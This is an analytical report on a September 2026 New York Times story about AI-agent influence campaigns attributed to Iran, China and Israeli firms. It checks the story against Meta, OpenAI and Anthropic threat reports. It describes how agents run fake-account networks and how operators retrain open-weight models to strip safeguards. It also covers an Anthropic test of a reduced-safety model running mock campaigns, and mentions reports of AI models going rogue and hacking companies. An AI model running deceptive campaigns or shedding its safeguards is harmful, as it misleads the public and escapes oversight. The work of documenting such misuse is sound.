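# The September 2026 New York Times report on AI-agent influence campaigns by Iran, China and Israeli firms

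## Influence operations, AI agents and open-weight models

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Governments and activists run such operations, as do firms that sell them to clients, a trade researchers call influence-for-hire. The basic tool on social media is the fake account. An operator invents an identity (the persona), gives it a face and a biography, and posts under its name. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls networks of such accounts coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB). Its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) defines CIB by whether the accounts work together under false identities to mislead people, regardless of what they post. After removing a network (a takedown), a platform usually publishes a short description of it.

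The September 2026 New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) described operations in which AI agents did nearly all of this work, using Chinese models that anyone can download. The size of that change would depend on what the work consists of and how much of it software was already doing.

### The work, stage by stage

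Researchers divide influence operations into stages in different ways. *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, starts with reconnaissance and ends with "actualization", when the targets change their minds or act. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) lists ten phases, from acquiring email addresses and accounts to surviving a takedown, and adds that not every operation passes through all ten. Six stages are enough for asking who does the work: setting goals, obtaining accounts, building personas, writing posts, distributing and coordinating them, and adjusting to results. Nimmo and Hutchins deliberately left out strategic goals because investigators can observe what an account does but can only guess at what its operator wants. This is awkward because goal-setting is probably also the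 last stage that people would hand over to a machine.

The Internet Research Agency, a company in Saint Petersburg that US prosecutors indicted in 2018, is the standard case of people doing all six. According to the US Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, it employed hundreds of people under a management group, with departments for graphics, search-engine optimisation, IT and finance. KCUR (2018), a Kansas City public radio station, reported that its social media arm had more than 80 employees by July 2016 and that its monthly budget had passed $1.25 million by that September. In an internal memo of February 2016, quoted by the New Statesman (2018), managers instructed staff to "use any opportunity to criticize Hillary and the rest". Staff counted the likes, comments and shares on their posts and reviewed their own work, according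 to WTVR's *See fake social media posts linked to Russia* (2018).

Renée DiResta of Georgetown University, speaking with Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues (2025) on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, recalled that the personas were narrow, such as a Black woman of a particular age or a young right-winger. The Russians in their twenties who played them got the slang wrong. To avoid such mistakes, they copied real Americans' posts, which gave investigators another way to find them.

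The agency also ran bots. A bot is an account or program that acts automatically, often by fixed rules, and DiResta complained that people confuse these "dumb accounts" with the human trolls. A person writes the text and the schedule, and a script repeats them. Nimmo and Hutchins cite a Mexican operator who showed on video the spreadsheet he used to coordinate automated Twitter activity in 2018. Operators still use this method. In a network from Ukraine and Bulgaria that Meta removed in 2026, one cluster of accounts posted identical messages within moments of each other. Such posting takes little effort and is easy to spot.

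Chatbots first helped influence operations overcome the language barrier. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who were probably a social media team at a private Chinese company with provincial-government clients. They asked ChatGPT in Chinese for short English comments and cartoons that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, which fake accounts then posted on X. They also asked for code to automate logins and for help polishing their work reports, one of which described testing topics, formats and audiences in turn. People ran the campaign and used the model mainly for writing. The campaign got almost no response, and OpenAI put it in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

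Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an influence-for-hire operation that the company shut down that year. The operator used Anthropic's model, Claude, to decide whether each of more than a hundred fake accounts would like, share, comment on or ignore each post it came across.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An AI agent is a program that lets such a model choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. It also needs instructions, tools (such as a web browser or an email account), and a memory, which may be just a file of notes. The model picks an action, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats.

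Suppose the secretary of an amateur choir tells an agent to find a rehearsal hall for Thursday evenings, within two miles, for under £40. The model first outputs a search query, which the program runs in the browser, returning a list of halls. The model picks one, and the program opens its booking page, which shows that Thursdays are taken. The agent writes "St Mark's: no Thursdays" in its notes and tries the next hall, where it fills in a booking form. It gets an error message about a missing phone number, finds the number in its instructions and submits the form again. Depending on how the secretary set it up, it might then pay the deposit or ask her first.

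A fixed script would have failed at the error message unless its author had foreseen it. The practical difference between an agent and an ordinary bot is that an agent can adapt, including on a sign-up page or in a comment thread. Several agents could coordinate accounts by sharing notes or by having one assign tasks to the rest. Agents also fail in ways scripts do not, for instance by misreading a page and then basing ten further steps on the mistake. As late as August 2026, Meta wrote that it had "not yet seen these capabilities deployed extensively at scale" by hostile operators.

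The table sets out who does the work in a pure example of each type.

| Stage | Human troll farm | Scripted bot network | Operation using a chatbot | Operation run by agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Managers or clients | Operator or client | Operator or client | Operator or client |
| Obtaining accounts | Staff register or buy them | Script registers them, or operator buys them | Staff, perhaps with scripts | Agents register them, or operator buys them |
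| Building personas | Staff | Operator's template | Staff, with AI text and pictures | Agents, from a brief |
| Writing posts | Staff | Operator writes, script copies | Model drafts, staff choose | Agents |
| Distributing and coordinating | Staff | Script, on a schedule | Staff or scripts | Agents |
| Adjusting to results | Staff and managers | Operator rewrites the script | Staff, with the model's help | Agents, until the operator changes the brief |

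Real operations combine methods from different columns. Accounts are the clearest example because they can be bought. Meta found about 575,000 mass-produced accounts in Pakistan, most of them dormant, and judged that they were probably being kept for later use, since older accounts look more genuine than new ones. A campaign that buys accounts like these doesn't have to create its own, however advanced its agents are.

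### Hosted and open-weight models

Training a model sets billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what it produces. The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's computers, which process every request. This let OpenAI see that the data-centre team wrote its prompts in Simplified Chinese, and ban the accounts. Anyone can download, modify and run the weights of an open-weight model. The press and officials usually call these models "open-source", a term that strictly covers more than the weights.

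Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University gave Rozenshtein and colleagues an innocent example of running a model privately. A colleague had sent him a link to leaked documents in Mandarin, which he does not read. He did not want an outside company to see them, so he installed a language model on his own controlled network and fed it the pages in chunks. No provider had a record of his requests or could have cut him off. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, makes the same point about influence operations in a reprint of the Times article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), saying that no company can shut down a model that runs on private hardware.

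Releasing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards, which are the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and can run it without the filters. The officials who spoke to the Times said the operators had turned safeguards off in most of the campaigns.

An open-weight model can also run on a commercial host, which can monitor its customers much as OpenAI does, so the name of a model does not reveal whether anyone could monitor its use. Even when no one is monitoring the model, social media platforms can still catch the campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user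 asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. By the user's own account, the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

### Autonomy as a matter of degree

An influence operation is autonomous to the extent that its stages run without a person deciding or approving each step. An operator can automate some stages and leave others to people. In the 2025 case, the model chose the accounts' reactions, but the operator had set up the personas and the clients had supplied the politics, so Anthropic wrote of users orchestrating such systems "semi-autonomously". Human oversight can also vary within a single stage, where a person may approve everything, check a sample or look at nothing. The choir secretary, for example, changes her agent's autonomy by ticking a box, and the hall that receives the booking cannot tell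 whether she has done so.

Loose wording hides how much people do in these campaigns. Meta describes automated systems that need "minimal human intervention per unit of output". A system that posts 100,000 comments could fit that description even if someone spent a month designing it, because the work per comment would be very small. The officials in the Times article spoke of agents handling "every stage", but their list began with creating accounts, so it did not include choosing goals.

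A claim that an influence campaign is autonomous is best assessed one stage at a time. Each stage may be the work of a person, a fixed script, an AI system with human approval, or an AI system without it, or it may be unknown which.

| Stage | What to ask | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Who chose the audience and the message? | Contracts, memos, the agents' instructions |
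| Obtaining accounts | Did agents register the accounts, or did someone buy them? | Platform sign-up data, sellers' records |
| Building personas | Did a person write or approve the identities? | Prompts and agent logs |
| Writing posts | Did anyone read the posts before they went out? | Prompts and approval logs |
| Distributing and coordinating | What determined which account posted, replied or shared, and when? | Agent logs; timing alone cannot separate an agent from a script |
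| Adjusting to results | When posts flopped or accounts vanished, who changed the plan? | Successive versions of the instructions |

The answer will often be "unknown", and an operation's use of a powerful model is not enough to change that to "AI without approval". The Chinese effort in OpenAI's February 2026 report used locally run open-weight models and still employed at least hundreds of people. Autonomy is also separate from success. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the network-analysis company Graphika, found that operators had AI tools create content and personas. They produced more content faster, but it was of low quality and reached few real users.

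### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of the records in the right-hand column above sit with the operator. Everyone else works from substitutes.

Officials may be best placed to know who approved what, because an intelligence service can in principle intercept an operator's messages or break into its computers. But readers cannot check an unnamed official's account, and a word like "autonomous" may have passed through several people before it reached a reporter.

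A takedown record is more reliable on a narrower set of facts, because platforms can see sign-up details, network addresses and advertising payments, and can count accounts and followers. Nimmo and Hutchins point out that outside researchers often have a better view of behaviour across several platforms. When Meta attributes an operation, it typically reports "links" to people in a country without publishing the underlying evidence. It may disclose almost nothing about automation. In its 2026 entry on an Iranian network aimed at Americans, Meta says that some of the content was AI-generated but does not mention agents. This omission is weak evidence for or against their use, because a platform can see what an account does but often cannot see what directed it.

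For the models they host, AI companies have the prompts, which are the closest thing to an operator's own working notes. Prompts can also contain boasts. In its February report, OpenAI cautioned that its evidence about a romance scam came mainly from the scammers' own inputs and that it could not verify their figures. Agreement between two companies helps, provided they did not start from the same tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and Meta's August report both describe a network promoting a bogus think tank, the International Burke Institute. Meta found its part after OpenAI had shared information, so its report is stronger corroboration of the network's details than of its discovery.

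Operators know what they did, but they have reasons both to exaggerate it and to deny it. When Facebook removed about a hundred of the Internet Research Agency's Instagram accounts before the 2018 US midterms, the agency claimed that these were a small part of its operation and that it had already decided the elections. Russian military intelligence instead played down the exposure of its persona "Alice Donovan", who afterwards told an editor that she had deleted her Facebook account herself. A company's denial deserves the same caution as its sales pitch, although a specific denial can at least be compared with other records.

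Leaked documents reveal plans, system designs and sometimes clients, but they were often written for a boss or a buyer. DiResta told Rozenshtein and colleagues about a Russian contractor that bragged of losing only 1% of its accounts to detection, and about Chinese documents that record the number of messages sent but contain little on whether anyone answered.

Experiments avoid the problem of motive, but they can show only that a campaign is possible, not that Iran or anyone else has run one. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises a 2026 test in which Anthropic had its Claude Mythos Preview model try to run whole campaigns on a mock social media platform with moderators. The company used a version with reduced safety training, to measure ability rather than willingness. This version met on average 59.5% of 70 success criteria in a voter-suppression scenario and 42.1% in one about inflaming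 social divisions, but Anthropic judged that it still needed "substantial human direction" for most steps. The ordinary version refused from the start. Newer models have appeared since, so the scores are better read as a minimum for what current models can do.

It is even harder to tell whether an operation changed anyone's mind, because nobody can observe the same public without it. Brett Benson, Goldstein's colleague at Vanderbilt, gave the example of Taiwan's 2024 election. The party that Chinese propaganda had attacked won, but it might have won by more without the propaganda.

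## What the New York Times reported and who its sources were

On 18 September 2026, Sheera Frenkel, Eli Tan and Dustin Volz published an article about four campaigns that used Chinese open-weight models. US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers had investigated the activity and traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to state-backed actors and the other two to private companies in Israel.

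The New York Times described much of the activity for all the campaigns together. It reported that operators downloaded a model, used it to create agents, and deployed hundreds of them on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents opened accounts, posted about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages. The Times also reported some details of individual campaigns. Iran's accounts posed as ordinary Americans and criticised the Republican Party. US officials said China had tested the same methods. IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, admitted letting agents run accounts but called this defensive research.

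Telling the story this way makes it harder to check, because a statement about "the campaigns" can be true of only some of them.

### Who vouches for each claim

The independent experts the Times named talked about AI agents in general. Apart from IntelEye's co-founder, most of the people who talked about these campaigns were unnamed.

| Claim in the Times | Who vouches for it | What a reader can check |
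|---|---|---|
| Operators released hundreds of agents | The reporters, in their own voice | No public count exists |
| Agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok | The reporters, in their own voice | Meta lists accounts it removed, but not who or what registered them |
| Agents handled every stage | Unnamed US officials | No public logs or prompts |
| Operators switched off safeguards in most of the campaigns | Unnamed US officials | No public copy of the models they used |
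| The campaigns were crude | Unnamed security researchers | No stated measure of crudeness |
| States backed the Iranian and Chinese campaigns | Unnamed US officials, citing investigations | Meta reports links to "actors in Iran" without naming the government |
| Two campaigns came from private Israeli companies | Unnamed US officials, citing investigations | IntelEye's statement about its own accounts |
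| The Iranian accounts had nearly 80,000 followers | The reporters | Meta's figure of 79,400 for a network that fits the description |
| AI now sits in systems that need little human intervention | Meta's August report | The report, where the sentence is longer |
| No company can shut down a model on private hardware | Kyle Chan, Brookings Institution | How open-weight models work |
| Agents can pass for human users, and campaigns led by them will become more common | Kyle Crichton, Georgetown University | Later events |

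"Hundreds of agents" gives little idea of how many accounts there were, and no idea of how many people were behind them. An operator can have one program work through fifty accounts in turn, or start fifty copies of it with one account each, and the posts would look the same.

Summaries of the article differ on its most important claim, the officials' statement that agents handled "every stage" of the campaigns. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, published the next day, repeats that phrase and the officials' list of stages, from creating accounts to coordinating messages. The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), a summary by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, says agents carried out "nearly the entire process". This weaker wording allows for some human involvement, which at least one campaign seems to have had. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, told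 the Times that his company had bought its accounts. If that is true, agents did not create the accounts in that campaign, and the officials' description does not fit all four campaigns.

The claim about safeguards is hard for outsiders to verify. An official might know it from an operator's files or messages. A researcher who had only the posts could make only a weak guess, because a model that was always willing to write such posts produces the same text as one retrained to stop refusing. IntelEye may be an exception to the officials' "most", because Sellek spoke of studying "models with insufficient safeguards", which does not necessarily mean his company switched any off.

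*الاستخبارات الأمريكية تفكك شبكة «وكلاء ذكاء اصطناعي» إيرانية على وسائل التواصل* (2026), an article in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, reports that the researchers were less concerned about these "crude" campaigns than about future ones, since better systems could imitate real users more closely and hold conversations that are hard to tell from human ones. It is unclear whether "crude" refers to the posts, the personas or the software. The four campaigns may also be unrepresentative, because investigators catch clumsy operations more easily than careful ones.

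The label "state-backed" also depends on the officials' account. Meta's entry links the Iranian network only to actors in Iran, which is evidence of where the accounts came from but not of who ordered them. Describing the Israeli firms as "private" leaves open who hired them, since a private company can have a government as its client. Meta also removed a network from Israel in the first half of the year and judged that its operators were working for several distinct clients, whom it did not name.

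The officials work for a government that is in conflict with Iran and competes with China over AI, which gives them a motive to make Iranian operations and Chinese models sound dangerous. But they also pointed to companies in Israel, an American ally, which they probably would not have done if they only wanted to embarrass adversaries. Their account of the Iranian personas also fits what Meta had published a month earlier. This gives some support to what they said about the accounts and posts, but not to what they said about the agents, which Meta's entry does not mention.

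### Why the officials were alarmed

The officials worried most about how much of the work AI could now do. According to Al Bayan's account of their argument, AI had previously supplied a campaign with a fake picture or a misleading post, but it could now open the account, write and publish the material, and respond to other users. The officials also told the Times that AI had let the operators run larger campaigns than real users could on their own.

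The worry is also about cost. The Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of people, while an operation run by agents might need only a few people, some computers and a model that is free to download. According to Anadolu's summary, crude campaigns still mattered because publicly available systems had automated work that used to take many people. If that is right, groups much smaller than a state can run influence operations, which is consistent with two of the four operators being private companies.

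The numbers published so far are smaller than the officials' claims about scale suggest. Meta's entry on the Iranian network lists 35 accounts, which a few people could run by hand. Sellek said only about 1,000 of IntelEye's accounts worked. Neither figure disproves those claims, because Meta counts only the accounts it removed from its own platforms and Sellek has an interest in making his company's work look small. But no public record yet shows any of the four campaigns doing something a well-staffed troll farm could not have done.

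Both named experts gave reasons to expect more such campaigns. Chan said that nobody can cut off a privately run model. Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at CSET, told the Times that agent-led campaigns would probably become more common as the technology spread. He added that agents could run many accounts and "blend in and look more like a human user".

His remark is consistent with the researchers' "crude", because they were describing four campaigns and he was describing what agents can do. In the comments that the summaries relay, neither he nor Chan confirms how these operations worked. Readers who see their names and institutions in the article could easily mistake their comments for confirmation that the campaigns were autonomous.

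The article came out 46 days before the US midterm elections of 3 November. Within hours, the Israeli news site ynet retold the story in *מטריד ומסוכן במיוחד* ("Especially disturbing and dangerous"). According to that article (Adelson, 2026), Washington's greatest fear was that someone would use the technology against American voters before the election.

The officials feared a future attempt to sway the midterms and did not identify one already under way. The Iranian accounts had been active in the first half of the year, and IntelEye's agents had joined discussions about an Israeli election. The officials had some grounds for their fear, because the Iranian campaign showed that a foreign operator was willing to use accounts posing as Americans against one of the two parties in an election year.

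Readers of the article already had other reasons to worry about AI. The Jerusalem Post mentions recent stories of AI models that had gone rogue and hacked companies. IsraelInfo's *NYT*, a Russian-language summary, connects the campaigns to a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk had backed and President Trump had rejected. IsraelInfo treats the bot campaigns as another example of the same danger, and argues that no single country could contain it while anyone can download Chinese models and disable their safeguards.

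### "First-of-their-kind" and "one of the first times"

The Times called the campaigns "First-of-Their-Kind" in its headline. In the article, the officials said this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign.

The headline rules out any earlier campaign of this kind, while the officials' wording allows for several. Their wording also covers far fewer campaigns. It excludes agent-run campaigns that used an American model, and those in which people opened the accounts, even if agents wrote and posted everything. The headline drops both conditions and refers only to "Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns". It also names Iran and China but not the Israeli companies, which account for half of the campaigns.

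Editors usually write a newspaper's headlines, which may explain the mismatch. It matters because many people read only the headline and other outlets copied it. The Jerusalem Post printed three versions in one article: "first-of-their-kind" in the headline and opening sentence, "first time Chinese models were used like this" in a subheading, and the officials' "one of the first times" in the sentence under that subheading. Adelson wrote that states and private companies had begun running fully autonomous campaigns "for the first time" and did not mention earlier cases.

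Anadolu's version, "among the first known cases", is the most careful. The word "known" is useful because there may be agent-run campaigns that nobody has caught.

### Four missing words in the Meta quotation

To support its account, the Times quoted Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report*, published in August. The quotation describes AI as part of automated systems that produce, adapt and distribute content "with minimal human intervention", but leaves out the words that follow in Meta's sentence, "per unit of output".

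Those words limit the claim to the work behind each post. Suppose ten people who write 1,000 comments a day by hand connect their accounts to a language model and post 100,000 a day instead. The human work per comment falls by 99%, but all ten people still work full time choosing targets, fixing the software and replacing accounts that Facebook has removed. The shortened sentence suggests that they have almost nothing left to do.

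Meta was also more tentative than the quotation implies. It wrote that recent developments "suggest a transition" towards AI as infrastructure, which The Jerusalem Post reported as a statement that AI "is now" embedded in such systems. The newspaper also quoted Meta as having seen a "technically significant development" in the malicious use of AI. Meta wrote that "perhaps" the most significant development was that operators were "experimenting" with tools to automate making and spreading content.

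That passage was not about agents either. Meta's example was a commercial operation in Israel whose automated accounts used an AI company's service to mass-produce comments, so that the operation's main accounts would look popular. The operation automated both writing and distribution, but a fixed script that requests a comment from a model and posts it could do the same. Elsewhere in the report, Meta wrote that it had not yet seen hostile operators use agents extensively at scale, and that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks "continue to constrain full automation of adversarial operations".

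Meta had reasons to sound calm, since it was defending the record of its safeguards. But it warned that the defenders' advantage would probably not last. It also said that every influence network in its report had used generative AI in some form, which a company trying to play down the problem might have left out. Meta's report supports the claim that operators are automating more of their work, but the Times had only its unnamed sources for the claim that agents were running whole campaigns.

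### What later coverage added and what it changed

Outlets in English, Hebrew, Arabic and Russian retold the story within two days. The versions in The Jerusalem Post, Anadolu, Al Bayan and IsraelInfo contain no new interview, document or set of accounts. IsraelInfo links to Meta's report, so its readers can look up the original wording. For checking the claims, these four outlets and the Times count as one source.

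Several retellings exaggerated the story. The clearest error was about which models were used. The Times linked DeepSeek, a model from the Chinese company of the same name, to IntelEye. But two days later Fialkov (2026), in *סוכני AI של דיפסיק* ("DeepSeek's AI agents"), wrote on an Israeli technology site that Iran, China and the Israeli companies had all moved to agents built on DeepSeek. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, and it is unclear from the officials' account which ones Iran or China used. The mistake could mislead anyone trying to work out which developer's safeguards had failed.

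The number of accounts spread in the same way. Anadolu and Al Bayan attribute "thousands" of accounts to IntelEye, whose co-founder said it bought 10,000, of which about a tenth worked. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) is a repost on ChinaTechNews, and the rest of its headline is about how Iran and China used them. The headline therefore attributes an Israeli company's figure to two governments, and says agents created accounts that the company said it had bought. *צבא הבוטים החדש* (2026) ("The new bot army"), on the Israeli news site Walla, similarly says that agents set up and ran thousands of accounts, and gives the Iranian network as the first example. Adelson's subheading says IntelEye used agents to "take over" a thousand accounts, which sounds like hacking.

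Retellings also changed who did what. Al Bayan's headline says US intelligence "dismantles" the Iranian network, but the article describes no such operation. Meta had removed an Iranian network that fits the description after an internal investigation. IsraelInfo's headline says Israel, China and Iran are building bot armies, but its text attributes the Israeli campaigns to private companies with no link to the state. IsraelInfo also credits the story to sources in the intelligence community, while The Jerusalem Post and Anadolu credit US officials. Intelligence agencies did investigate the campaigns, but the people who spoke to the reporters did not necessarily work for them.

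Adelson made the strongest claim about autonomy. He described armies of bots that "no longer need a human operator in the background", but in the next sentence he said they work "almost" without human involvement. Only the second description is close to what the officials claimed; the first goes well beyond it. He also called the November vote a midterm election for the presidency and Congress, although Americans do not elect a president at the midterms.

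Descriptions of the safeguards changed more than any other detail. Officials had said that operators disabled the safeguards in most of the campaigns. Adelson left out "most", and IsraelInfo reported that the models had no barriers against illegal actions. The Jerusalem Post described safeguards "designed to verify users", which sounds like the checks a platform makes when someone signs up. Getting past those checks is different from retraining a model, and a campaign might have to do both.

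Some changes weakened the story's claims. Al Bayan changed "most" to "a number of cases". It also reported Crichton as saying that agents could become sophisticated, whereas in the English quotation he says they already can be.

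## The Iranian network in the press and in Meta's records

Iran's campaign is the easiest of the four to check, because Meta described what appears to be the same network a month before the Times article came out. The officials and researchers who spoke to the Times found the Iranian campaign especially worrying.

According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, the fullest reprint of the article, AI agents generated accounts that posed as everyday Americans in major cities. The accounts tagged journalists and politicians in comments and spread popular memes and views hostile to the Republican Party. They were active in the first half of 2026, and nearly 80,000 people followed them.

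Meta gave more detail in the last of nine case studies in its August report. It had removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts linked to "actors in Iran". The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers living in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They ran what Meta called civic meme accounts, and they tagged real journalists and politicians to propose working together on content. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, published the same day as Meta's report, adds that the operators sent direct messages to prominent political figures and news outlets. None of these approaches succeeded.

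### One network or two?

| Detail | The Times | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Americans | Americans |
| Personas | Everyday Americans | Activists, students, graphic designers |
| Claimed homes | Major cities | Washington, San Diego, Atlanta and others |
| Tagging | Journalists and politicians, in comments | Journalists and politicians, in posts |
| Content | Memes, anti-Republican views | Memes, anti-Republican views, the Israel-Palestine conflict, immigration |
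| Followers | Nearly 80,000 | About 79,400 |
| Period | First half of 2026 | Report covers mainly the first half of 2026 |
| Origin | The Iranian state | "Actors in Iran" |
| Accounts | No figure for Iran | 35 |
| Role of AI | Agents generated the accounts | AI generated some of the content |

The first seven rows match so closely that the two descriptions very probably concern one network, though neither the Times nor Meta has confirmed this. The Times cited Meta's August report in the same article without making the connection. It said that Meta had identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns that used AI, "without providing details". Meta gave plenty of detail about the Iranian accounts, but very little about the AI.

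The follower figure would prove little on its own, even though it looks like the best match in the table. The same Meta report describes another Iranian network with about 77,200 Instagram followers, which a reporter could also round to "nearly 80,000". That network mainly targeted Azerbaijan, so the American personas and the tagging rule it out.

If there was only one network, the press report and Meta's report may not be independent. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that the company had shared information about the operation with US law enforcement. The officials could have learned about the accounts that way, and the reporters could have taken the follower count from Meta's report. The match between the two reports would then be weaker support for the press report than it looks.

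### Why Meta did not mention agents

Meta said that some of the network's content was AI-generated, and Axios specified that this included memes, but neither mentioned agents. Axios judged that the tactics "aren't especially novel", although it found the follower count and the breadth of engagement notable. Meta estimated the reach as "moderate". Both accounts are much less dramatic than the Times report, but Axios was judging what Meta had disclosed and may not have known about the agents.

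The officials may have known more than Meta. The operators connected only through proxy or hosting addresses in the United States and Canada. A proxy passes on someone else's traffic, so the platform sees the proxy's address instead of the user's. A hosting address belongs to a data centre that rents out servers. Meta would see the same address whether an agent was running on a rented server in Virginia or a person in Tehran was logging in through that server. An intelligence service with access to the operators' own computers could tell the difference.

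However, Meta does report automation when it recognises it, as it did for the Israeli network and the one from Ukraine and Bulgaria, and it reports none for the Iranian accounts. Agents that paused and varied their behaviour as people do might have escaped notice, but the researchers who spoke to the Times called the campaigns crude. Meta's statement that it had not seen agents used extensively at scale does not rule out their use in the Iranian network, because 35 accounts would hardly count as "at scale".

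The officials may also have been counting accounts on other platforms. The Times named X and TikTok as well as Instagram and Facebook, though it was describing all four campaigns together. Iranian operators do work across platforms. The Jerusalem Post reported on a Clemson University study of at least 61 accounts affiliated with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Of these, 47 were on X, nine on Instagram and five on Bluesky, according to Fox News' *Iranian regime spreading anti-Israel propaganda across dozens of social media accounts*. If the network in Meta's August report had been spread across platforms in the same proportions, its 31 Instagram accounts would have been part of a network of about 210 accounts.

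Two details are evidence against a much larger network. Meta mentions a presence on other platforms in six of its nine case studies, but not in this one. The Times's follower figure also almost exactly matches Meta's total for Instagram alone. A network several times larger should have had more followers, unless the accounts elsewhere had almost none or the reporters applied Meta's number to the whole campaign.

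The Times and Meta are less likely to have been describing different networks, because Iran would have had to run two operations in the same half-year with the same disguises, the same habit of tagging journalists and politicians, and nearly the same number of followers. The weak evidence for two networks is that the operators of an earlier Iranian network created new accounts after Meta removed it in late 2025. Some of these were dormant American personas that Meta thought the operators were saving for later. AI agents might have taken over some of those personas, but dormant accounts are a poor match for a campaign with a large following.

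Finally, somebody may have overstated the role of agents by describing AI-made memes as AI-made accounts. OECD's *Meta Dismantles Iranian AI-Driven Influence Network Targeting US Citizens* (2026), an AI incident database entry whose summary is labelled as AI-written, had overstated Meta's findings in a similar way three weeks before the Times article. According to the entry, the network used AI to "generate and disseminate" political content and to "manage fake social media accounts". Meta had reported only that the network used AI to generate content. The entry also rounded the number of followers to "nearly 80,000". There is no evidence that the Times relied on the entry, and the newspaper attributed its account to people with knowledge of the campaigns.

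Both descriptions most plausibly concern the 35 accounts, perhaps with some others on X or TikTok. It is much harder to tell whether officials had better information about the agents or whether officials or reporters exaggerated. Meta could narrow this down by publishing how the accounts were registered and how regularly they posted.

### What a follower count measures

Meta's figure is the number of accounts that followed at least one of the 31 Instagram accounts. A follower of three of them counts once. If F₁ is the set of accounts following the first Instagram account, F₂ the set following the second, and so on, then Meta reported the size of the union of all 31 sets:

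|F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ F₃₁| ≈ 79,400

The network's 31 Instagram accounts had an average of at least 79,400 ÷ 31 ≈ 2,561 followers. This is a minimum because the 79,400 figure counts each follower once, even if they followed several of the accounts. If every follower had followed exactly two of the accounts, the average would have been about 5,100.

Meta did not publish how the followers were distributed among the accounts, and the average is a poor guide to any particular one. Axios attributes the 79,400 followers to the meme accounts, so the invented students and designers behind them may have had very few. If five meme accounts had attracted almost all the followers, they would have averaged around 16,000 each.

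The Times wrote that nearly 80,000 "people" followed the accounts, but Meta counted follower accounts. One person can have several accounts, and some followers may be bots or fakes that an operator bought to look popular. Meta did not say how many of the followers were genuine or how many were in the United States.

Even genuine followers may not pay attention. The earlier Iranian network in Meta's records had about 41,000 Instagram followers but, in Meta's words, "negligible engagement from authentic communities". The August network did better, with engagement that a spokesperson described to Axios as "meaningful but limited", without giving a number. Axios noted that state-backed campaigns usually get little engagement.

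Views are an even looser measure. *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives figures for Iranian accounts after the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Their narratives drew an estimated 224 million views and just over 126,000 engagements, or roughly one engagement for every 1,800 views. An engagement could be an angry reply, and none of these counts measures persuasion. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

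### Meta's other Iranian networks

Meta described five Iranian networks in its two threat reports of 2026. The March report covers networks Meta removed in the last quarter of 2025, and the August report mainly covers the first half of 2026. The table gives the minimum average for each network, calculated as above.

| Report and main audience | Facebook accounts | Instagram accounts | Instagram followers | Minimum average | AI use that Meta describes |
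|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March: United States | 8 | 294 | 41,000 | 139 | Profile pictures |
| March: Azerbaijan | 367 | 360 | 34,000 | 94 | None |
| August: African countries | 23 | 11 | 4,200 | 382 | Polished graphics |
| August: Azerbaijan | 15 | 96 | 77,200 | 804 | Images, videos with invented characters |
| August: United States | 4 | 31 | 79,400 | 2,561 | Some content |

The March network aimed at Americans is the natural comparison. It began on X in 2024 and expanded to Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025, according to The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* (2026). Meta divided the network's accounts into "creators" and "amplifiers". The creators had detailed life stories and several AI-generated portraits each. One posed as an American political scientist with a PhD, and another as an Albanian satirical cartoonist.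 The creators shared posts by real, prominent pro-Palestinian figures, added captions and tagged those figures, probably to get them to share something in return. The simpler amplifier accounts liked and commented on the creators' posts to make them look popular.

Including its two Facebook Pages, the March network had 304 accounts and Pages, almost nine times as many as the network in the August report. It had only about half as many Instagram followers, partly because Meta caught it early. Meme accounts may also attract followers more easily than an unknown political scientist does. The comparison fits poorly with the officials' worry about scale, because if the main advantage of agents is opening and running accounts in bulk, the March network looks more like their work than the August one does.

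The operators' return to Instagram after the takedown looks even more like the work of AI agents. They gave up elaborate personas in favor of speed and volume. Apart from the dormant American personas, the new accounts did almost nothing but comment, trying to hijack conversations about protests and government crackdowns inside Iran. Meta said the quality of the content had dropped. It did not attribute any of this to agents, and people working quickly with a chatbot or a script could have done the same.

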